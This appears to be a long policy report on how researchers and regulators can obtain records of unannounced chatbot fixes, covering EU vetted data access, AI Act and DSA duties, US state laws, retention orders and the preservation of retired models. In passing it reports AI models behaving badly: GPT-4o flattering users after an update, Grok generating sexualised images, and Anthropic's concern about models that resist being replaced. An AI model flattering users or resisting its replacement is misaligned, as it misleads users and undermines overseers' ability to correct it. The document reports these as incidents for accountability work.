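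AlgorithmWatch may also have seen an unannounced change. Google claimed that it would not show AI Overviews for news or political topics. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily got them for searches about the German government, and several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. By late October such summaries had become harder to get. AlgorithmWatch thought this might be a response to a complaint that it and other organisations had sent to the regulator earlier that month, but it couldn't rule out other reasons. Its request asks about readers' clicks, so it would not settle the question. To do that, AlgorithmWatch would have needed to request Google's record of changes to the feature.

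It is unclear how far the request has progressed. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its vetted access to investigate Google. But AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only the application, and neither AlgorithmWatch nor the Commission has reported that Google handed over any data.

The procedure started slowly. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social networks, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The 80 working days allowed for any application from the first week had run out in about early March. In Germany, researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications that the regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land, which doesn't give the reasons. Early delays are normal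 for a new procedure, and the regulators were still writing guidance for applicants. But AlgorithmWatch had first applied in February 2024, for data on chatbots before that year's European elections, and had already waited 20 months for the rules that made an application possible.

### A fault that the company fixed last month

Suppose Tarn AI is based in Ireland, Tarn Chat is in the top tier, and the company quietly fixed the honey fault in late November 2026. A university team working with the newsroom applies for data on Monday 7 December.

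The team first has to show that the fault concerns a systemic risk. One wrong answer about honey does not qualify, but a pattern of dangerous advice about babies could, as a risk to both public health and the protection of minors. Vetted researchers may also study whether a company's measures against such risks work. A silent fix is arguably such a measure, so a study of whether it worked would fit the law's purpose well. The Irish regulator makes the final judgement.

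The team might ask for five kinds of data.

| Data | Do the rules mention it? | Would it still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn AI's own tests of the fix | Yes, if the company ran them before release | Probably, if it ran any |
| Dated record of changes to the model, system prompt and filters | Partly | Probably, since software teams normally keep one |
| Daily counts of questions about honey and babies, with the number of dangerous answers and refusals | Not by name | Only if the company counted them or still has the conversations |
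| The conversations themselves | Yes, in general terms, as records of what users saw and did | Depends on how long the company keeps them and what users delete |
| Internal messages showing when staff learned of the fault | No | Possibly |

The best support for the request is recital 13 of the delegated act. A recital explains how to read the rules but doesn't create duties of its own. This one gives examples of data that researchers can request, including data on how a company tested new features before releasing them. Such data includes the results of *A/B tests*, which compare two versions of a product on random groups of users. If Tarn AI tested its fix on 5% of users for two days, the results could contain the failure rate on real questions with and without the fix, which outsiders can't measure after a repair. But if an engineer added a line to the system prompt and released it to everyone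 without a test, there would be no such results to request.

The same recital lists "changelogs", but as an example of data about content moderation. The Act defines content moderation as action on material that users provide, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, so Tarn AI could argue that the record of changes to its answer filter is not covered. The researchers could reply that the recital's list contains only current examples and is expected to evolve. They could also cite Article 15 of the delegated act, which requires companies to supply any changelogs that researchers need to understand the data they receive. For example, a team that gets daily counts of refusals can hardly interpret a sudden jump on 25 November without knowing what changed that day.

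Internal messages are the weakest part of the request. Van de Kerkhof doubts whether even internal policy documents count as data. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that companies use this gap to narrow the term to anonymous, ready-made statistics. Without a definition, it is also unclear whether Tarn AI would have to search its logs and produce counts it had never made.

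If the regulator uses its full 80 working days, the request reaches Tarn AI in early April 2027. If the company doesn't object, the researchers get the data by the date the regulator has set. If it objects and mediation takes as long as the rules allow, the dispute ends around the second week of August, almost nine months after the fix.

By then much of the evidence could be gone. The delegated act doesn't require a company to preserve data while an application is pending, and it allows "the non-existence of the requested data" as a reason for not providing it. If Tarn AI deletes conversations after 30 days, as privacy rules may encourage it to do, those from before the fix will be gone by Christmas. A regulator could prevent this with a retention order, but researchers can't issue one. On the day they apply, they can send the company a list of the records they want and ask it to keep them.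 The company can refuse, but it can't claim later that it didn't know anyone wanted the records.

Vetted access is therefore poor for proving a single failure but much better for studying a company's practices. A team could ask for every fix Tarn AI made to health answers in 2026, with the dates and any test results. Those records last longer than conversations, and they would still be useful if they arrived in August.

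### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Companies have serious reasons to be careful with this data, especially conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, often in enough detail to identify them without a name. The researcher may also be at a university in a country with weak privacy laws or under political pressure, as van de Kerkhof warns. A draft of the delegated act would have required regulators to consult a privacy authority in some cases, but the final version only allows them to.

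The main safeguard is that the regulator sets the conditions of access for each project. It can require a *secure processing environment*, a closed computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not take it away. Each researcher gets a personal login, and the system records what they do. The regulator can also require confidentiality agreements, training and a date for destroying the data. For the honey fault, the team can avoid most of the privacy problem by asking for daily counts first and reading conversations only if the counts leave a question unanswered.

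Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Under recital 21, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. When a company claims that sharing data would harm it, the regulator has to consider how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the planned safeguards already deal with it. Tarn AI might reasonably refuse to let its full system prompt leave its premises, but it would have a harder time justifying secrecy about when the prompt changed.

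Security objections deserve more weight where the exact wording of a filter would help people get round it. If supporting documents such as changelogs would expose such a weakness, the company must warn the regulator and, where possible, offer other information instead. A list of the date and subject of each filter change, without the blocked phrases, would be enough for most studies of silent fixes.

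One problem with the safeguards is that the company may run the secure environment itself, which would let it see what the researchers are looking for. Researchers can suggest that somebody else run it, but the regulator decides, and the company prepares the data either way. However, the company can't restrict standard analysis tools unless the regulator's request allows it, so it has less control than Meta had over the 2020 election studies.

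Checking whether the data is complete is harder. Van de Kerkhof notes that the regulator and researchers have little opportunity to verify a company's claim that it doesn't hold something. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue for breaking the Act, but only if it finds out about the breach. The newsroom's own records can help. They show the exact wording and time of the 20 questions it asked Tarn Chat on 18 November, six of which got dangerous answers. If Tarn AI provides supposedly complete logs for that day and they contain only 15 of those questions, the researchers have good reason to ask what else is missing.

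## What laws, regulators and courts make companies disclose and keep

Researchers can get only the records that a company still has. The most useful rule for studying a failure that the company has already fixed would require it to keep a dated record of changes to a product already in use, store that record for years, and let the public read at least part of it. As of 5 December 2026, none of the main EU or US rules did all of this for an ordinary chatbot. Lawmakers mostly borrowed from product safety law, in which a manufacturer documents a product before selling it and again only after a major change. That approach works better for machines than for chatbots, because a company can rewrite a chatbot's instructions twice in a day.

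### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has the most detailed rules on records, but they cover only *high-risk* systems. These are systems meant for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or for safety functions in regulated products such as lifts. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose intended by its *provider*, the company that offers it under its own name. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about their health.

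The provider has to write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act. The documentation has to describe relevant changes during the system's life, which could include an edit to a system prompt. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after launch, so it could delete the record of an edit made in the ninth year as little as a year later.

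High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face, so other systems' logs might not show which prompt was in use. Regulators can demand the documentation and the logs but must keep them confidential.

Fixing one of these systems without telling anyone would often be illegal. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct it immediately and tell the businesses that use it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the cause and tell regulators what was wrong and what it did about it. The provider doesn't have to tell the public, so a job applicant rejected by a faulty system might never learn of the fault.

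The European Commission's *Article 73* includes a rule on repairs that destroy evidence. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten days if somebody has died. While investigating, they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This need not delay an urgent repair for longer than it takes to send a message. But the rule covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, and a company could argue that an emergency fix isn't part of one.

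None of these duties has any practical effect yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the lawmakers' reasons: technical standards and national regulators were late, and the burden on companies was heavier than expected. The amendments set no new date for Article 73, but it can hardly apply before the rules that define a high-risk system.

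Systems launched before the new dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, according to the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company selling a hiring tool could stay outside the rules for years by making only small changes to its design.

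For other systems, the European Commission writes in its FAQ that "in principle, the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications".

### The models behind chatbots

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the Omnibus did not postpone them.

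The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to keep up-to-date documentation of how they trained and tested each model and what the tests found. They must give it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or a national authority on request. They must also give some information to companies that build products on the model. The public gets only a summary of the training material.

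This documentation describes the model. A system prompt is part of the product built around the model, so the documentation would probably not record an edit to the prompt, but it should record retraining. The 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Companies that accept its transparency chapter promise to update the documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the earlier documentation until ten years after the model's release. If these commitments had applied to GPT-4o in April 2025, regulators could have asked OpenAI for the documentation of the update that made the model flatter its users. Most large developers signed the Code, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

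Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, must also document and report to the AI Office "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. This duty already applies, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it is separate from the one for high-risk systems. Signatories of the Code also agree to keep their incident records for at least five years. If a baby became seriously ill after a parent followed Tarn Chat's advice on honey, and Tarn AI's model was powerful enough, the company would probably have to report the illness and what it had done about the advice. But if the newsroom found the fault before any child fell ill, the company might have nothing to report.

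The AI Office can investigate a developer without waiting for an incident. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to check compliance, under the European Commission's *Article 91*. If that isn't enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request access through the API or to the source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine. These powers are far stronger than a newsroom's, but the office can't test an old version that the developer has deleted.

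### A new power over chatbots

The Omnibus postponed many duties, but it also gave the AI Office a power that could matter more for silent fixes. The office is now the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok apps. It also supervises AI built into the largest platforms and search engines under the DSA. It can demand access to these systems, inspect a company's premises in the EU and copy its records. Under the new Article 75a, it can also make the company "retain all data and documents" needed to check whether it complies with the AI Act. A company that disobeys can be fined, and one that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties.

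The power covers only the duties in the Act, and few of those apply to an ordinary chatbot. Telling a parent to feed honey to a baby doesn't by itself break any of them, so the AI Office would struggle to justify an order to keep Tarn Chat's logs.

It would have a much better case over sexualised images. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not designed for this if users can easily and repeatedly make it produce such images and it lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images and "correct observed or reported misuse". To prove that it corrected misuse, a provider will need to know when reports arrived, what it changed and whether the change worked. It would also have to answer outside evidence such as Reuters's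 tests of Grok.

The public might not learn that the AI Office has ordered a company to keep records, because the amendments don't require it to publish such orders. It does have to publish its decisions when it finds that a company broke the Act or accepts a binding promise to comply.

### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. They must also publish a report, but can remove confidential material from it. The same duties will soon apply to ChatGPT's search service.

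These rules could produce a useful record of major changes, but the company decides what to assess, at least at first. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle contrasts this with an estimate that Grok generated at least 23,000 such images.

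Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The European Commission is investigating and hasn't yet decided. If X never assessed Grok, it had no supporting documents to keep under the three-year rule, and the lack of a Grok assessment may be the most useful information in the public reports.

### California, New York and the White House

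California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and is strictest for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. These larger developers must include their assessments of *catastrophic risks*, roughly the risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage.

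SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A one-line edit to a system prompt would almost certainly not qualify, while extra training that made a model much better at designing weapons probably would. Developers have to judge the cases in between for themselves, and they could divide a large change into several small ones. It's unclear, for instance, how many of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o would have needed a report. Under a much broader definition, companies might have to publish a risk report every time they corrected a typo. Keeping a private, dated log of all changes would be far less work, but the law doesn't require it.

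Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to explain the removals and keep the full text for five years. They also have to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents include events such as the theft of model weights that leads to an injury, but not ordinary bad advice. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the state is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

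New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is much closer to California's law, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some provisions still differ markedly.

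New York's RAISE Act will require developers to file disclosures with the state, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, written after the December deal, adds that lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits. Like California's SB 53, the law targets severe risks, so it is unlikely to cover a short-lived prompt edit. But New York's financial regulator can write detailed rules and might use them to specify which changes developers must disclose.

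Audits have returned through a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor who could read a company's change records might learn more about unannounced fixes than any outside tester. But the announced deadlines don't cover logging changes, keeping old records or publishing the auditors' findings, and a company could withdraw from the accord without breaking the law.

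A federal agency runs America.gov, so the Federal Records Act requires the agency to keep records of its decisions, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request them. An official's instruction to stop the chatbot from discussing elections would probably count as such a record. Requests often take months, and the agency can withhold trade secrets and some internal discussions. Even so, reporters have a better legal way to find out why the America.gov chatbot refuses than they would with a private company's chatbot.

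### The order to keep Grok's records

Regulators can also order a company to keep records. On 8 January 2026, during the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, the European Commission ordered X to retain all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* describes this as a use of the Commission's supervisory powers under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 72, the Commission can make the largest platforms keep the documents it needs to check their compliance.

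The Commission can order a company to keep documents before opening an investigation. It had not opened one into Grok when it ordered X to keep its Grok documents, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* calls the order a preventive measure. A spokesperson summed it up as "Keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

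Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* mentions that the order extended one from January 2025 about the software that chooses which posts X's users see. When the Commission announced the 2025 order, it told X to keep documents about future changes to that software, so an order of this kind can cover silent fixes that a company has not yet made.

The Commission issued the Grok order on 8 January, six days before X announced restrictions on using Grok to undress real people in images, so the order should cover the records of that fix. But the scandal had begun in late 2025, and X could have deleted documents before the order. The order also preserves only what people wrote down. The Commission addressed it to X, but xAI develops Grok, so the companies might dispute whether it covers all of xAI's records, such as the weights of models it has replaced.

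On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. The retention order expires on 31 December, and by early December the Commission did not appear to have announced an extension. It could still extend the order, as it did the previous one. If it doesn't, this order will no longer require X to keep the documents, but X would still take a serious risk by destroying any that the investigators might request.

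### ChatGPT's logs and the New York Times

A much broader order in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows the drawbacks that preserving data can have. The newspaper and other news organisations wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They feared that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls would be especially likely to delete those chats.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them for most consumer accounts and many API customers. It did not have to keep them for Enterprise and Edu customers or for API customers with a zero-retention agreement.

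OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who were not involved in the lawsuit. The objection was strong, because people had deleted chats about their health or their marriages and reasonably expected them to disappear. The order did not make the chats public, and OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open the stored copies. But any large collection of private conversations can leak, and other litigants can ask for it. District Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order on 26 June.

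The two sides later agreed on a narrower arrangement, which Judge Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI could go back to deleting chats from 26 September onwards, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving chats from accounts that the news organisations identified.

In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so they predated the preservation order. Court confidentiality rules prevent the public from reading them.

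A random sample that large would be enough to study even very rare failures. If a chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer in one chat in a million, 20 million chats should contain about 20 examples. A regulator investigating a widespread fault could therefore order a company to keep a daily random sample, with names and other identifying details removed, and let the other chats be deleted as usual. The regulator would also need the record of changes to the product, because chat logs contain the answers but not necessarily the prompt or filter that produced them.

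American companies must also preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. An injured user's lawyer therefore often starts by sending a letter that lists the records to keep. If a company loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, a judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

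Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also gives companies some protection when they fix a product after it injures someone. In federal court, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. The rule is meant to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging repairs. It also weakens one argument for fixing a product silently, though a company may still worry about what a public explanation would reveal.

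### One line in a prompt, for one day

Suppose Tarn AI adds an instruction to Tarn Chat's system prompt to avoid questions about babies, and deletes the instruction a day later. Nobody is hurt. The table assumes that Tarn AI is large enough for all these rules to apply and that Tarn Chat is in the DSA's top tier.

| Rule | In force on 5 December 2026? | Would it capture the edit? | How long must the company keep the record? | What would the public see? |
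|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk documentation and logs | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, because Tarn Chat is not high-risk | Documentation for 10 years from launch, logs for at least 6 months | Nothing |
| AI Act, general-purpose model documentation | Yes for new models | Probably not | 10 years from release under the Code of Practice | Only the summary of training material |
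| AI Act, serious incidents with the most powerful models | Yes | No, because nobody was hurt | At least 5 years under the Code | Nothing |
| AI Office retention order | The power exists | Yes, if the order came first and covered prompts | As long as the order lasts | Possibly not even the order |
| DSA risk assessment | Yes for designated services | Only if Tarn AI judged the edit critical to a systemic risk | At least 3 years | An edited report, probably without the edit |
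| DSA retention order | The power exists; X's order runs to 31 December | Yes, if the order came first and covered prompts | As long as the order lasts | The order, if the Commission announces it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Almost certainly not | 5 years for text removed from published documents | Nothing about the edit |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | No record of the edit to keep | Nothing about the edit |
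| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Only if an auditor happened to look | No period announced | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| US court preservation order | Case by case | Yes, if prompts are relevant to the case | Until the court lifts it | What the parties file openly or present at trial |

Only the orders would reliably capture the edit, and somebody has to obtain one before the company deletes its records. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the regulator, and Article 75a doesn't require the AI Office to open a formal investigation before ordering a company to keep records. A newsroom could send a complaint as soon as it has sealed its first round of tests. The complaint would need to name the duty the newsroom thinks the company has broken, which is easy for sexualised images and hard for advice about honey. It should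 also ask for a narrow set of records, such as every version of the system prompt and filters since a certain date, with the results of any tests. A company can store those for years at almost no cost, and they contain few of the private details that made the order against OpenAI contentious.

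## Preserving old versions of models

Records can show when a company changed its product and what the company knew at the time, but somebody usually has to run the old version again to find out why it failed. A company that says it has preserved a model may mean any of three things. It may have stored the weights but stopped running the model. It may have kept the model available through the API. Or it may have kept everything needed to restore the product as it was on a certain date, including the system prompt, filters, search sources, settings and the software that connects them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't promise in their published retirement policies to keep the whole product.

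### Why the weights are not enough

In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" because somebody had edited its system prompt. If xAI had stored only the weights, a court that ran them today would get ordinary answers, and the people who reported the failure would look mistaken. The same could happen with America.gov if a prompt or filter caused its refusals. Other failures come from the app rather than the weights or prompt. In spring 2026, Claude Code became forgetful because a bug in the app deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

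Restored weights can also show faults that an app's users never saw. Willison explains that an earlier Claude model would deny that Donald Trump was president, because it had been trained on information about his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic corrected this with a line in the system prompt. Someone who ran the old weights without that line could still record a serious error.

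When a fault is in a model's weights, it is essential to store the version that has the fault. OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o in an April 2025 update made the model flatter its users. The two GPT-4o snapshots on OpenAI's current retirement list date from August and November 2024, before that update, so testers can't use them to study the flattery.

Repeating a test can also depend on the model's settings. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature control from the newest version of its API, and trying to set it now returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Testers who measured a failure rate at a temperature of zero can repeat the test only on older models, through an older version of the API. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* says that an exact rerun may also depend on the hardware and software used to run the model.

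In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested how consistently open models describe the structure of a prompt. Testing finished on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August the service that ran the models had withdrawn ten of the 15 named in the study. The weights may still be available to download, but Sarkar could not prove that the service had run the published weights unaltered.

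The study remained usable because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. Saved outputs show what a model did and how often, but rarely why. Sarkar initially reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, were inaccessible. A 60-second time limit in Sarkar's own software later seemed a likelier explanation, but nobody could check because the original models were gone. Keeping old versions can therefore protect companies from false accusations as well as expose their failures.

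### The Codex protest

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop offering Codex, an early model for writing computer code that shares its name with the company's current coding app. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported that 96 papers mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and that this was probably an undercount. It argued that when researchers can't reproduce a result on a newer model, they can't tell whether the model has changed or the original paper was wrong.

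According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was supposed to write better code. AI Snake Oil replied that it was worse than Codex in some settings. Even a better model would not have let researchers check old results. After the protest, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access for "a limited period of time" and decided who qualified. At the time, it kept dated snapshots of its newer models for only three months.

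*New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (2024), a comment by Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich in *Nature Communications*, called on developers and policymakers to find new ways of retiring models. These should balance companies' reasonable interest in restricting outdated models against the value of preserving them for research. Sarkar recounts that after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, nobody could resubmit the prompts from Johnson and Obradovich's own published study to it.

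Some researchers now collect a model's answers while they still can. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents two collections of AI-written texts, one in English and one in Czech. It mostly samples models that companies offer only through an API, because anyone can archive an open model and run it later. The work came too late for the original GPT-3 of 2020, which the paper describes as "probably lost forever". The public can no longer use that model, but OpenAI may still have the weights.

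The problem has grown with the use of AI in research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The share is probably above half now, because the researchers counted GPT-4o, with 1,318 mentions, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set one.

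### What the companies keep now

Anthropic has made the clearest promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons were the loss to users and researchers, the safety risk from models that resist being replaced, and the possibility that models have welfare. It did not mention outside investigations. The promise doesn't cover system prompts or filters, and it gives nobody outside the company a right to use the stored models.

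Anthropic went further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its app and to API users who apply. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would grant access liberally but was not committing to do the same for every model. API requests to its other retired models return an error. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its release, and is due to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January.

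OpenAI does not promise in its retirement policy to keep models' weights. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, brought it back after users complained, and withdrew it again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day by then, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. An API alias for the model, "chatgpt-4o-latest", ended the same month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model*.

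On 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI gave no reason on its retirement page. It does say there that developers can sometimes pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, which could help a well-funded investigation.

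Google sometimes answers requests for an old model with a newer one, which is riskier for testers. Google's change log shows that it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated". But since 1 December it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A newsroom that reran a saved test of 2.5 Pro today could get a full set of answers from a different model without noticing. Google announced the 2.5 Pro switch a month ahead, but the 3.7 Flash switch did not appear in its log until requests were already going to the newer model. Testers should therefore read the log on the day of every retest.

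When a company retires a model, returning an error message leaves better evidence than substituting another model, but it can break products that other companies have built on the old one. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied code changes in public software projects and estimated that 82% of the switches away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. One app hid the resulting errors and identified every dog as a golden retriever. So when a smaller company's AI product suddenly fails, the cause may be that another company retired the underlying model.

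### What it costs

Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public "scales roughly linearly" with the number of models. Storing a model without running it costs little. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, one copy costs $40 a month, or $480 a year.

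To run the model, the company has to load all of it into the memory of specialised processors. If each processor has 80 gigabytes, the weights alone fill 25 of them, and the conversations need additional memory. At $3 an hour each, 25 processors cost $75 an hour, or about $657,000 a year. The storage and rental prices are round assumptions, but even if either were wrong by a factor of two, running the model would still cost hundreds of times as much as storing it.

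Popular models are cheap to use because many people share the processors. Google now charges $20 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot, so 200 answers of 500 tokens each cost $2 in total. A retired model with a few users a week would need a full set of processors that would sit idle most of the time.

A company could cut this cost by loading an old model only for booked sessions, since researchers and courts can wait. Running it for 24 hours a month at $75 an hour would cost $21,600 a year. Engineers' time may cost more than the processors, because companies keep rewriting the software that runs their models, and somebody has to keep the old models working with it. These costs are a good reason to retire a model from public use but not to delete it.

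### Who could hold the copies

Someone outside the company could also keep a copy of an old model and help decide who may use it. The main designs for doing this differ in who could open the copy and when.

| Design | Who holds the copy | Who could use it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company archive | The company | Its own staff, and outsiders if it agrees or a court or regulator orders it | Until the company deletes the copy or closes |
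| Independent escrow | A separate organisation, under a contract | People named in the contract, such as a regulator or a court's expert | After an agreed event, such as a lawsuit or the company's closure |
| Legal deposit | A national library or archive, under a law | Regulators at first, the public later | After a period set by law |
| Release of old weights | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone | From the day of release, permanently |
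| On-demand access | The company or a research centre | Approved researchers, who can send questions but not copy the model | In booked sessions |

A company archive is the easiest to set up, but the people who control it may have an interest in what it shows. In escrow, which is already common for ordinary software, a supplier leaves its source code with a third party, and the customer gets it if the supplier goes out of business. In a reply to Vale in *AI model history is being lost*, one reader suggested a central charitable foundation for old AI models because they doubted that any leading company would release its own.

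Through legal deposit, national libraries get a copy of every book. Government records are a closer comparison for AI models, because the public has to wait for them. British departments must transfer their records to an archive after 20 years (Canning and Jaillant, 2025, *AI to review government records*). Someone with a lawsuit cannot wait that long, so a deposit law for AI would have to give regulators and courts access much earlier.

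Scientists have also tried on-demand access. *FAIR principles for AI models* describes a setup that let other researchers send requests to its models on a public supercomputer. Those were small scientific models that anyone could already download, so the example shows that the arrangement works technically but not that a company would accept it.

### The objections

The weights of a recent model are worth stealing, because a rival would get the benefit of expensive training for free. A company archive adds little risk, since the company has to guard its current models anyway and can keep old ones encrypted and offline. Escrow and legal deposit create new targets, and a national library has little experience of guarding files that a foreign intelligence service might want. The library could hold only a hash of the weights until the model was obsolete, and later use the hash to check the company's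 copy. On-demand access lets researchers use an old model without handling its weights.

An unsafe model harms nobody while it is in storage, but a copy of an old product lacks every safeguard the company has added since. OpenAI has good reason not to offer the public the most flattering version of GPT-4o again, and xAI should not bring back the version of Grok that undressed people in photos. Both companies could still let an approved team run the old version on a closed system. Releasing the weights is the worst way to preserve such models because nobody can undo it, and people who have the weights can remove the remaining safeguards. For a harmless model, release may be the best option, since access then doesn't depend on any company's survival. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing open weights with the published paper when a result has to stay reproducible for a long time.

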